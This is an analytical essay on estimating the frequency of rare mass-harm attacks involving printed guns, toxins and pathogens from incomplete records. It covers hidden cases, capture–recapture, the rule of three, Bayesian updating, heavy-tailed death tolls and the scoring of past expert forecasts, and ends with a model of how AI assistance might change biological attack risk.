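Taking the headline's figure of 300 literally would overstate the number of working guns, which was five, about sixtyfold. That figure is almost as large as the number of printed guns that police in Everytown's 20 American cities recovered in all of 2024. But five may be too low for some purposes. The district's police commander pointed out that guns that didn't work yet might have worked later, and the 50 receivers better indicate what the workshop could have gone on to produce. A firearms expert still had to examine the items, so the official numbers could change.

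Totals from large police operations can be just as hard to use. News Wire reported that Tasmania Police first gave a combined total of 1,207 privately made or printed parts for New Zealand's joint operation with Australia. Four days later, New Zealand announced that it had seized 1,489 printed parts by itself. Either the first total was incomplete or the two police forces were counting different things. The operation's total may also include the Canterbury raid, which took place in the same week, so a researcher who added the two together might count hundreds of parts twice.

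Tasmania Police listed 808 imitation guns and gel blasters, which are toys that fire soft pellets, separately from 603 whole firearms. Adding the two figures would more than double the apparent number of guns. Schaufelbühl and colleagues also put imitations in a separate category, but they counted an object as a printed firearm if its maker meant it to fire, whether or not it worked. In at most a few dozen cases, the police found only parts. Fewer than 186 cases must therefore have involved a usable printed gun. Buybacks can also raise the count by giving people a reason to print guns, as when the American participant printed items to exchange for gift cards. The organisers later changed the rules.

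Official definitions of terrorism also differ. The FBI's count of domestic terrorism incidents includes ideologically motivated threats against specific victims, whereas DHS counts only acts that endanger life or could destroy critical infrastructure. The FBI could therefore count a threatening email that DHS would exclude.

Better police recognition causes a different error. If officers recognised 40% of the printed guns they found one year and 80% the next, the count would double even if the number of guns stayed the same. The second count would be more accurate, but the increase would be false. When Wellington police said in November that they were seeing more people with printed guns, they may have been describing more guns, better recognition or both.

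### Ricin cases in the United States

Estimates of how often people try to make or use ricin show how large the correction for hidden cases might be. Righetti used a list on Wikipedia to count about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. But some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. Righetti suggests that the police may choose not to publicise some cases.

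If the specialists are right, there have been about 250 cases since 2001, and the public list contains only about 3% of them. That is possible, but American criminal charges are normally public, so most of the 240 or so missing cases would have to be ones that prosecutors dropped or charged as something else, or court cases that Wikipedia's editors overlooked.

Righetti calls the specialists' figure an "intention rate", so the ten a year may include people who talked or asked about ricin but never took the practical step that would make it an attempt. That could explain part of the gap. The specialists' figure also rests on experience that outsiders can't check. Without better evidence, it makes sense to do any calculation with both 0.3 and ten a year and see whether the conclusion changes.

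### What hidden attempts do to the success rate

Hidden attempts also affect estimates of how often people succeed. Of the 48 recorded attempts by individuals seeking biological agents, 10 (21%) succeeded. If the true number of attempts were 30 times higher, as the specialists think it is for ricin, there would have been 1,440, and the success rate would depend on what happened in the 1,392 that nobody recorded.

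| Success rate among hidden attempts | Total acquisitions | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.7% |
| 2.1%, a tenth of the recorded rate | 39 | 2.7% |
| 21%, the same as the recorded rate | 300 | 21% |

Multiplying the number of attempts by 30 and leaving the success rate at 21% is an easy mistake, because hidden attempts may not have succeeded as often as recorded ones. The calculation produces 300 acquisitions, 290 of them unrecorded. If all the hidden attempts failed, the number of acquisitions would still be ten, and the correction would change only the estimate of how many people tried.

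Most hidden attempts probably failed, because someone who gives up after a week leaves little evidence, while people who succeed and then attack someone tend to be discovered. But those who acquire a toxin and never use it may stay hidden, and so may some of the most capable people.

Studies of drug producers provide some evidence that skill helps people hide. *The Québec Synthetic Drug Market*, a study by Chartrand and Thibault-Vézina for Quebec's provincial police, examined laboratories that police found between 2000 and 2010. The ten largest working laboratories had run for an average of 19.5 months before police found them, compared with 7.5 months for ten medium-sized ones. *A Capture–Recapture Model to Estimate the Size of Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, 2007) also found that Quebec cannabis growers who grew plants without soil, usually on large and sophisticated sites, had a lower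 risk of arrest than growers with smaller operations.

These were commercial producers with money to spend on secrecy, and the laboratory averages leave out any sites that police never found. Even so, these producers are a reason not to assume that every hidden attempt was incompetent. The true success rate is probably well below 21% but above 0.7%.

### Why detection rises with severity

The more people an attack kills, the harder it is to miss. Someone who tries to make a poison and loses interest may leave no trace, but even a single death involves relatives, a doctor and perhaps a coroner, any of whom may suspect a crime. If, for illustration, each victim independently gave investigators a 5% chance of discovering the attack, they would have a 40% chance of discovering an attack with ten victims and a more than 99% chance of discovering one with 100.

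Real victims aren't diagnosed independently, because doctors who misdiagnose one may misdiagnose them all. But a sudden loss of 100 lives attracts journalists, politicians and specialist investigators, which makes discovery more likely than the example suggests. The FBI and DHS could count fatal domestic terrorist attacks individually, but nobody could count abandoned plots that way. The agencies recorded four attacks that killed four people in 2020, and at least four that killed 13 in 2021.

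Nearly all mass-harm events are on record, but many failed attempts are not. The Oklahoma City bombing was one of roughly 9,000 recorded bombings in the United States since 1995. If the true number were 18,000, the share of bombings that killed at least 100 people would fall from one in 9,000 to one in 18,000, but there would still have been one such attack in about three decades. The higher attempt rate and the lower success rate cancel out in the expected-count formula.

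Accounting for unrecorded attempts should therefore raise estimates of how many people want to do harm much more than estimates of how often mass harm happens. These attempts still matter for forecasts, because a better tool might help people who previously failed unnoticed.

An attack is easy to detect when it does a lot of harm at one time. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, according to a public inquiry, and for most of that time nobody suspected him, because the patients died one by one and their deaths looked natural. His crimes show that a high death toll can stay hidden if the deaths are spread over many years, although he was a professional and his crimes don't count as mass harm because they were separate acts. The large Quebec laboratories suggest that an ambitious plan can also be hard to detect before anyone is hurt.

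### Attacks that look like natural outbreaks

Biological attacks are the main exception, because people can notice an outbreak without realising that someone caused it. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon deliberately contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, making 751 people ill. Health officials spotted the outbreak quickly but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They learned it was an attack a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused former aides. Nobody died, and the group was far too large to count as amateur.

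An outbreak that kills many people can also be blamed on the wrong cause. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992. That deception depended on a state's power to control doctors and documents, which no amateur has. But the cause of an outbreak can remain uncertain even when millions have died and many governments want to know it, as with the disputed origin of Covid-19.

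So the record of biological mass harm by amateurs is less certain than the record for bombs and guns, whose victims rarely appear to have died naturally. There is no known case, but an unexplained outbreak could have been one. A single such case in the past 50 years would raise the worldwide rate from zero to 0.02 events a year. That would be an important discovery, although 50 years could easily pass without an event at that rate.

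### Secret plots that nearly succeeded

Police or intelligence agencies may also have stopped deadly plots without telling anyone. Suppose they stopped four such plots in the past 30 years, each with a 50% chance of killing at least 100 people. Without their work, there would have been two more mass-harm events on average, a large addition when the known number is so small.

Whether the estimate should include those two events depends on its purpose. A forecast of how many attacks will succeed if policing stays equally effective should start from the record of completed attacks, because that record already includes the effect of the police. An estimate of how many people are willing and nearly able to cause mass harm would be too low if it left out the secret plots. The forecast would also be too low if attackers learned to avoid whatever had exposed the earlier plots.

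Plots that failed through luck are different, because the next one might not fail. Many of these are publicly known, since a bomb that doesn't go off is usually left where people can find it. The Columbine attack, for example, would have killed far more than 13 people if the main bombs had worked. Because there are so few completed attacks to count, near misses like this are useful evidence of how easily the total could have been higher.

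There is reason to doubt that many such plots remain secret. Police like to announce their successes, and New Zealand police even publicised drug raids in which they found just one printed gun. Serious charges also usually lead to a public trial. But intelligence agencies sometimes have good reasons to protect their sources, and outsiders can't rule out that a few important cases have stayed hidden. Righetti points out that government agencies with private information may be better placed than outside researchers to reduce uncertainty about how many people make attempts.

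### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing from a record. Biologists invented it to count animals. They catch some turtles in a lake, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included about half the turtles in the lake.

The same reasoning works with two lists of crimes. Suppose a journalist has a list of 60 printed-gun cases, a police force has a list of 40, and 20 cases are on both. The journalist found half of the cases that the police knew about, and so probably found about half of all cases. The estimated total is 120:

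**total cases = first list × second list ÷ cases on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120**

The two lists contain 80 different cases between them, which leaves about 40 that neither the journalist nor the police found.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning being on one doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. If the journalist gets most stories from police press releases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 30 shared cases instead of 20, the formula gives a total of 80. The estimate will be too high if the journalist deliberately looks for cases the police missed, because the overlap will be too small.

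The two worldwide collections of printed-gun cases, by Schaufelbühl and colleagues and by Dass, can't show the true total. Both depend mainly on public reports, so a case that police kept quiet is likely to be missing from both. Comparing them could show how many publicly reported cases each one is missing, but not how many cases never became public.

#### Illegal gun owners in the Netherlands

Researchers can also use a single list if it records how often police caught the same person. Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, estimated how many people illegally owned guns in five Dutch police regions in 1998 and 1999. Police had caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and five three times. Since so few of the 2,638 were caught again, the chance of being caught must have been low, and police must have missed many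 more owners.

The calculation uses each person caught to represent similar people who weren't, so someone with a 25% chance of being caught represents three others. Assuming every owner has the same chance, it gives about 42,000 people who were never caught. Letting the chance vary with age, sex, police region and criminal history raises the estimate to about 60,000. If that is right, police caught about 4% of illegal gun owners over the two years.

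The method assumes that one arrest doesn't affect the chance of another. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that people may carry guns less often after an arrest, or may go to prison and be unable to carry one. Either would reduce repeat arrests and make the estimate of the hidden population too high. If police watch known offenders closely, repeat arrests will be too common and the estimate too low. Duplicate records also distort the estimate, because an arrest entered twice looks like two arrests. The Dutch police files contained many duplicates, and the researchers had to use a version from which the police had removed as many as they could.

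#### Synthetic-drug producers in Quebec

Chartrand and Thibault-Vézina used a similar method to estimate how many people were involved in making synthetic drugs in Quebec. The method relies on people who appear in the records more than once, but none of the 71 people tried in court over 11 years had faced production charges more than once. They therefore used police investigation files and counted everyone with a clear link to the laboratories, including couriers and financiers. They estimated 770 people for 2006–2010 and 1,288 for 2008–2012.

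Chartrand and Thibault-Vézina thought that at most 30 of these people had the knowledge, experience and skill to run a laboratory. Counting everyone in the larger estimates as able to make synthetic drugs would therefore overstate the number at least 25-fold.

The study's estimate of hidden laboratories relied on a cruder method. Over 11 years, police had found 23 drug-making laboratories. To estimate how many police had missed, the researchers borrowed detection rates from a study of cannabis growing and adjusted them, because synthetic-drug laboratories are harder to find. Rates of 1.6%, 4.6% and 11% implied 156, 56 and 24 active laboratories, a sixfold range that comes entirely from the choice of detection rate. The researchers considered 56 the most likely.

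Capture–recapture would work much less well for people who want to cause mass harm. They are too rare, and after an arrest or an attack they are usually dead or in prison for a long time, so few could appear in the records twice. Using two lists doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. If each list has ten cases and two are on both, the estimated total is 50. With one shared case the estimate is 100, and with none the formula gives no answer. Every version of the method also misses people whom nobody could have caught, such as someone who never takes a printed gun out of the house or mentions it to anyone.

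### When nobody would be left to keep the record

Human extinction could never appear in a historical record, because nobody would survive to write it down. This problem is called observer selection. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction over the past century had been either 0.01% or 1%. Humanity would have had a 99% chance of surviving the century at the lower risk and a 37% chance at the higher one. In both cases, anyone who looked back would find a century without an extinction.

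Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our survival. Some think survival is evidence that the risk was low, because survivors are more likely to exist in a safe world than in a dangerous one. Others think it is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. The disagreement matters for Ord's estimates of existential risk, since a long history without extinction looks much less reassuring if the second group is right.

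Only survivors can record a disaster, but this barely affects estimates of how often disasters smaller than extinction happen. Almost everyone would survive an attack that killed 100 people, or even a million, which is about one person in 8,000. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave more than seven billion people to record it. The lack of such attacks by amateurs is therefore evidence of how rare they are, and it needs almost no correction for this bias.

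That evidence also has some bearing on the risk of extinction. Anyone who tried to kill all of humanity would be much more likely to kill some people, or nobody, than to succeed, and people would be left who could report the attempt, as happened with the RISE plot in 1972. If many people were making serious attempts, there should be more recorded cases like RISE, although an attempt that ended before anyone was hurt could have gone unrecorded.

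## What few or no mass-harm events can rule out

No amateur is known to have killed 100 people with a printed gun, a toxin or a pathogen. Attacks that deadly are hard to miss, so the true number of such attacks is probably zero or close to it. That is weak evidence that the risk is low if there were only ten chances for one, but much stronger evidence if there were 10,000.

### The rule of three

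Suppose each case of some kind has the same chance, *p*, of ending in mass harm, and the cases are independent of one another. The chance that none of *n* cases ends that way is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record, and call it the 95% upper limit. Unless there are very few cases, the limit is close to three divided by the number of cases, so this shortcut has the name "rule of three":

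**95% upper limit on the chance per case ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an event**

For the 186 printed-gun cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected, the limit on the share ending in mass harm is 1.6%. The researchers found about 46 cases a year from 2021 onwards, and if 1.6% of those had ended in mass harm, there would have been a massacre with a printed gun about every 16 months. The 186 cases alone can't rule out that rate. Nobody expects it, because no lone attacker has killed 100 people with guns of any kind.

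| Cases, none known to have caused mass harm | Number | 95% upper limit per case |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who acquired a biological agent | 10 | 26% |
| Printed-gun cases linked to terrorism | about 25 | 11% |
| Biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | 38 | 8% |
| Individuals' attempts to get a biological agent | 48 | 6% |
| Printed-gun cases of all kinds | 186 | 1.6% |
| American methamphetamine labs seized in 2004, if half the reports were real labs | about 11,850 | 0.025% |

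The table uses the exact formula because the shortcut gives slightly high limits for the smallest groups (30% for the first row). The limits are highest, and so rule out the least, where the cases most resemble the feared attack, because there are usually fewer such cases. Someone who has acquired a biological agent resembles a bioterrorist much more than a drug maker does, but only ten such people are on record, so the record can't exclude a one-in-four chance that the next one kills 100 people.

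The limits also assume that the cases are independent. If many of the people in the 186 printed-gun cases used the same design and learned from the same online group, the cases might count as only 60 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 5%.

Adding unrecorded cases would lower the limit on mass killings per case but not per year, because the number of cases per year would also rise. Counting years instead of cases is a simpler way to limit the yearly rate.

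### Thirty years without an event

If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of this kind, gives the chance of seeing none:

**chance of no events = e^(−yearly rate × years)**

By the rule of three, thirty years without an event give a 95% upper limit of 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1 events a year. So if no amateur anywhere has caused mass harm with a toxin or pathogen since the mid-1990s, we can be fairly confident that the average rate was below one a decade. Starting in 1970 would lower the limit to about 0.05 a year, but only by adding decades when far fewer people had access to modern biology.

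Here is how three claims about the yearly rate compare with 30 quiet years.

| Claimed rate | Expected events in 30 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1% a year | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10% a year | 3 | 5% |

Thirty years without a mass-harm event are about 19 times as likely if the annual rate is 0.1% as if it is 10%, which is substantial evidence against the strongest claim, 10%. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so the record hardly helps to choose between those two rates. It would take about 330 such years to distinguish 0.1% from 1% as well as 30 years distinguish 0.1% from 10%. Many serious disagreements about biological attacks are between rates this low, so no one can settle them by waiting.

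The 19 to 1 ratio compares how well the two claims fit the record. It doesn't mean the weaker claim has a 95% chance of being right. Someone who started with good reasons to think the 10% claim was 19 times as likely as the 0.1% claim would think them equally likely after 30 quiet years.

A single event also leaves the rate very uncertain. Since the start of 1995, only one amateur bombing in the United States has killed at least 100 people, the one in Oklahoma City. For one event in 31 years, the usual 95% range for the rate runs from about one every 1,200 years to one every five or six years.

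### Combining the record with an earlier belief

People rarely start from nothing. They may know how hard a task is, or how often similar attacks have happened, and they need a way to combine that knowledge with the record. For yearly rates the most convenient method uses a gamma distribution, a curve that spreads a belief over many possible rates. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the easiest way to understand them is as an imaginary record of *a* events in *b* years. To update the belief, one adds the real record to the imaginary one:

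**new average rate = (a + events observed) ÷ (b + years observed)**

For example, someone who expects about one mass-harm event every 20 years, but isn't very sure, could choose *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, which gives an average rate of 0.05 a year. After 30 years with no events, *a* is still 1 and *b* is 50, so the average falls to 0.02. Their estimated chance of at least one event in the next ten years falls from 33% to 17%.

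The result depends on how firmly the original belief was held. An imaginary record of ten events in 200 years also averages 0.05 events a year but represents much more confidence. Thirty years without an event would lower that average only to 0.043.

The method also shows how much people can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a pessimist starts with an average rate of one event in five years and an optimist with one in 1,000 years, a difference of a factor of 200. After 30 years without an event, the pessimist's average falls to one in 35 years and the optimist's to one in 1,030, which still differ by a factor of about 29. Neither has made a mistake, even though the pessimist's estimate changed a great deal and the optimist's hardly at all.

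### Why nothing happened

Two different explanations can fit a record with no attempts equally well. In one hypothetical world, a million people can make some weapon, and 0.01 per million of them attempt it each year. In another, only 10,000 people can make it, but one per million of them attempts it each year. Both worlds average 0.01 attempts a year, so both have a 74% chance of going 30 years without one. Another 300 years without an attempt would not help to tell them apart, because the four-factor formula multiplies ability by the attempt rate, and the record is evidence only about the product.

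If a new tool made ten million people able to cause mass harm, and they attempted it at the same rate as those who were able before, there would be 0.1 attempts a year in the first world and ten in the second.

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently engineer a virus and carry out an attack, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. The top of that range is almost 18 times the bottom, so 405,000 capable people would produce the same expected number of attacks as 23,000 if they made attempts at about one-eighteenth the rate.

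#### Evidence from people who wanted to succeed

To separate the two explanations, we need cases where we already know one factor. With drug labs and printed guns, we know the motivation, since most of the people involved want the product.

Police found thousands of American drug labs in 2004, which shows that many amateurs can do technical work without an institution. For weapons no harder to make than methamphetamine, lack of skill is therefore unlikely to be the main reason mass harm has been so rare. More likely, most people able to do such work don't want to kill anyone, or they fail at a later step. The 0.025% limit in the first table also supports this, although it comes from people whom the police had stopped and who mostly wanted money.

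In 19 of the 20 far-right terrorism cases involving 3D-printed guns that Dass counted, police intervened before anyone fired the gun. These suspects wanted to kill, so lack of intent doesn't explain the lack of deaths, and at least some suspects already owned the parts or equipment. Policing is a third explanation for few or no mass-harm events, but police could stop fewer attacks if attackers became more careful.

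The evidence about ability soon becomes unreliable as tasks get harder. Someone with an 80% chance of completing each step will finish a five-step process about a third of the time and a 15-step process less than 4% of the time. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues showed a similar drop in success between single tasks and the full set. Drug makers' success shows that amateurs can learn one repeatable process, but it doesn't show that they could make a contagious virus.

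Evidence about intent probably carries over better. The rarity of even the simplest attacks suggests that few people want to kill strangers, and there is no obvious reason learning biology would make a peaceful person murderous. The exception is again someone who wants to kill everyone, who might have lived quietly for years and so not appear in any record of simpler attacks.

The main reason mass harm from toxins and simple weapons is so rare is probably that few people intend it. For contagious pathogens, both explanations remain plausible, and the scarcity of mass-harm events can't show how much each contributes.

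### When one event outweighs the rest

The calculations so far count an attack that kills 100 people the same as one that kills a million. This is a problem because deaths from terrorism have a heavy tail, meaning that most attacks kill few people but very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A single attack can therefore kill more people than hundreds of earlier ones combined.

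Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The deadliest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. They fitted several curves to the death tolls of attacks that killed about ten or more people, and calculated the probability that at least one attack in those 40 years would kill 2,749 or more. To allow for chance, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of the data.

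| Curve fitted to the largest attacks | Chance of at least one attack as deadly as New York, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |

The researchers couldn't reject the log-normal, the stretched exponential or the power law as a fit to the data, yet the highest estimate from these curves is about three times the lowest. The curves differ mainly where there are almost no attacks to check them against. Even so, every estimate is well above zero. Clauset and Woodard got similar results from data that stopped in 1998, so a careful analyst could have seen before 2001 that an attack several times deadlier than any on record was a real possibility.

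Under a power law, the chance of an attack falls by a fixed factor each time its size grows tenfold. In the full database, attacks ten times as deadly were about 25 times as rare. Among international attacks, where attackers and victims came from different countries, they were only about 8.5 times as rare. If the international pattern continued without limit, larger attacks would account for more deaths than smaller ones, and the average number of deaths in past attacks would be a poor guide to the future because it would leave out the rare attacks that kill the most people.

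In an *Editorial* (2013), the statistician Susan Paddock noted that other researchers had questioned both the modelling of extreme events and the assumption that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging process. The second objection is especially serious for forecasts. For 2012 to 2021, the study gave a 4–12% chance of another attack as deadly as the one in New York if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were about 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. No such attack happened. The study gave that outcome a 54–81% chance at 2,000 attacks a year, so it is almost no evidence against the method.

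This approach doesn't transfer directly to amateurs with pathogens. The database mostly contains bombings and shootings, and al-Qaeda, which carried out the September 2001 attacks, was a large organisation. There have been too few deadly biological attacks to fit a curve to, and a contagious agent's death toll doesn't have the physical limits that a bomb's does. But for pathogens too, the largest event so far may be much smaller than the largest one possible.

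#### A small chance of many deaths

An event can therefore be unlikely in any given year and still account for many expected deaths. Righetti estimates that there is currently a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker or very small group will cause an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. Allowing for the uncertainty in each part of the model, he gets around 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. The central estimate is equivalent to the death toll of an Oklahoma City bombing every month. The six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his model gave a median chance of 0.1% a year and the same 2,000 expected deaths a year.

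At 0.15% a year, there is a 96% chance that 30 years will pass without such an epidemic. Almost everyone living through those years would be unable to tell that risk from zero. By comparison, the only American bombing by amateurs that killed more than 100 people averages between five and six deaths a year since 1995.

The estimate of 2,000 depends heavily on judgement, and the attackers Righetti considers include people with doctorates in biology, so the figure for amateurs alone should be lower. But thirty years without an event is not an argument against the estimate, because that record limits only how often mass harm happens, not how many people the first event might kill.

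### Warnings that have reached their deadline

We can score old forecasts with the same arithmetic. Each forecast implies a chance that no mass-harm event would happen, which we can compare with the chance a less worried forecaster gave.

#### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire about weapons of mass destruction to 132 national security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world.

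| Type of attack | Average for five years | Average for ten years | Median for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorism | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 20.1% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 27.1% | 39.8% | 40% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of the attacks in the forecast had happened. That is fair, although the biological and chemical questions were only about "numerous fatalities", with no number specified. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to several truck bombs. Dozens of people died, mostly from the explosions, and a determined defender of the forecast could argue that these attacks counted.

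Booker and colleagues' conclusion that the experts predicted poorly is too harsh if we take each question separately. An expert who put the risk of nuclear attack at 29.2% also gave a 70.8% chance of no attack, which is what happened. One of the study's comparisons treats only answers of 0% as correct, but an expert who said 5% wasn't wrong just because nothing happened. The study's results table also mistakenly gives an 82% chance of no attack in ten years for both chemical and radiological weapons, when its own formula gives 74% for chemical and 67% for radiological.

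A decade without such an attack disproved only the forecasts of 100%. Four of the 79 experts who answered the question about a nuclear attack within ten years gave that forecast, as did three experts for a chemical attack.

The estimates look worse when combined. Lugar's report put the combined risk at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He warned against calculating it by multiplying the separate figures (which gives 80% over ten years), because the risks are not independent. At 70%, the chance of a decade without an attack was 30%. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 5% would have put that chance at 95%, so the outcome favours the sceptic's estimate by about three to one. If the rate implied by the 70% had continued until the end of 2025, the chance of no attack by then would have been about 8%.

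Booker and colleagues also tried a Bayesian update, similar to the gamma calculation but for probabilities instead of rates. They used the spread of the experts' answers as the starting belief and updated it on the absence of attacks. The average estimated probability of a nuclear attack within ten years fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They meant this only as an illustration because they doubted the survey's quality, but it shows how little one decade without an attack should change such an uncertain belief.

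Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but of the 119 documents citing it that Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) found, 105 used its results with little or no criticism. Their appendix quotes a paper that reported the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States, and a post on a homeland security website that reported chances of 30 to 40% as an increase of 30 to 40%. Anyone scoring an old forecast needs its original wording, because later accounts may describe a different prediction.

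The opposite mistake is to think that an estimated probability of an attack means one must happen. In December 2009, a post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid. But the estimates allowed for five years without an attack, and four years without one did not make an attack in the fifth more likely.

#### The commission of 2008

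The congressional commission's forecast that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 is harder to score, because the commission did not define how serious the attack had to be. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* described the forecast as being about biological or nuclear weapons. In April 2013, a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and two other officials, but nobody was hurt. Ricin is a biological toxin, so on a literal reading the forecast may have come true, though few people who heard it can have had such an attack in mind.

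If the ricin letters don't count, what the commission forecast didn't happen. "More likely than not" means at least slightly more than 50%, and at that minimum, the outcome favours a sceptic who had said 5% by about 1.9 to 1. This ratio can't be multiplied by the three to one from the Lugar survey, because the commission's five years fall within the survey's ten, and that would mostly be counting the same quiet period twice.

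#### What a missed forecast shows

One missed forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster unless they were nearly certain the event would happen. If a forecaster had given a 50% chance of a mass-harm event in each of five separate periods and none had occurred, the evidence would favour a sceptic who said 5% each time by about 25 to 1, and it would be reasonable to stop trusting the forecaster. A single miss can't justify that, and it can't show whether the danger never existed, precautions worked or the world was lucky.

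An event would have been much stronger evidence than its absence. If a forecaster puts the chance of an attack in a given period at 50% and a sceptic puts it at 5%, an attack favours the forecaster's estimate by ten to one. Three quiet periods of the same length together favour the sceptic's by only about seven to one, so one attack would have outweighed them. People who give warnings can therefore be wrong several times and still deserve a hearing, but they can also exaggerate for a long time without anyone being able to show it.

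The people who give the warnings may also be biased. A 2005 *Wall Street Journal* column, which Baxter and colleagues quote, argued that arms experts tend to overstate risks because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. That is plausible, but the survey's results can't confirm it, because a decade with few or no mass-harm events could also have followed honest estimates of 30%.

#### How Rees lost the bet

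Pinker won his bet with Rees, although no one had found out where Covid-19 came from. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, reported in December 2024 that they had agreed two years earlier on a way to settle it. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The criterion came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which closed with the answer "No".

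Ridley thinks the wrong man won. He says most of the agencies had taken no position, which he attributes to bureaucratic inertia, and argues that China's agency was never going to blame a Chinese laboratory. The result therefore depended more on whether officials would make a statement than on what had happened in Wuhan. Rees and Pinker seemed to agree with part of this. Rees told Ridley that the odds had moved towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put its probability at 0.6, so he won even though he thought the facts probably favoured Rees. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas a scientific belief should take account of all the evidence. He wrote that the original bet had been too vague to settle and that his winning it did not resolve the scientific question.

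Other forecasters still favour a natural origin. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported that superforecasters in a new poll did so at about the same rate as two years earlier. The blog's author won $250,000 by betting that their view wouldn't change, partly because decisive evidence about a disputed event rarely appears four to six years afterwards.

The result of Rees's bet with Pinker is of little use for scoring Rees as a forecaster, because Pinker's win shows only what the agencies had said, not whether the disaster happened. Rees evidently thought the disaster more likely than not, since he had offered much the same bet in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* and wrote there that he hoped to lose it but didn't expect to.

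Rees's reasons for making the bet are easier to check against the record. He predicted that by 2020 "thousands – even millions – of people" would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. If a million people have had that ability since the start of 2020, there have been nearly seven million person-years without a known attack that caused mass harm. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.4 successful attacks per million capable people per year, which would mean that hardly any of them want to use the ability. If only 5,000 people have had it, the limit is 200 times higher, and the lack of known mass-harm attacks is weak evidence about what they want.

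## Adjusting the estimate when tools improve

The most serious objection to estimating risk from past rates is that almost everyone in the record of misuse worked without today's AI models. If a tool lets people succeed where they used to fail, their past failures are a poor guide to what they will do next, just as the early years of printed guns were a poor guide to later years.

The objection applies more to some factors in the expected-count formula than to others. A chatbot that explains laboratory work can raise the share of people who are able to make a weapon, but it doesn't add people to the population and has no obvious effect on how many of them want to kill. A forecaster can therefore change the factor the tool affects and keep the old figures for the rest. But the lack of attacks is evidence only about ability and intent combined, so the starting value for each has to come from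 other evidence.

### Righetti's model with better tools

Righetti's model does this for one kind of attack, an epidemic that a lone attacker or very small group causes with an engineered virus. An attack counts as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. The model has six inputs. Five come from the four factors in the expected-count formula, with ability split into success in the laboratory and success with everything else. The sixth is the number of deaths.

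He compares the present with a scenario in which AI gives novices good laboratory and planning help. In that scenario, the share of science graduates who could make a known virus in a laboratory rises from 1% to 11%. Table cells with three figures give them for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates, and other people who could afford to try.

| Input | Now | With AI help | Main basis |
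|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | Education and income data |
| Success in the laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Judgement; experts disagree |
| Success with practical obstacles | 65% / 26% / 26% | Same | Judgement, using records of terrorism |
| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Judgement |
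| Share of attacks that become epidemics | 20% | Same | Judgement, partly from private interviews |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | Data on natural epidemics |

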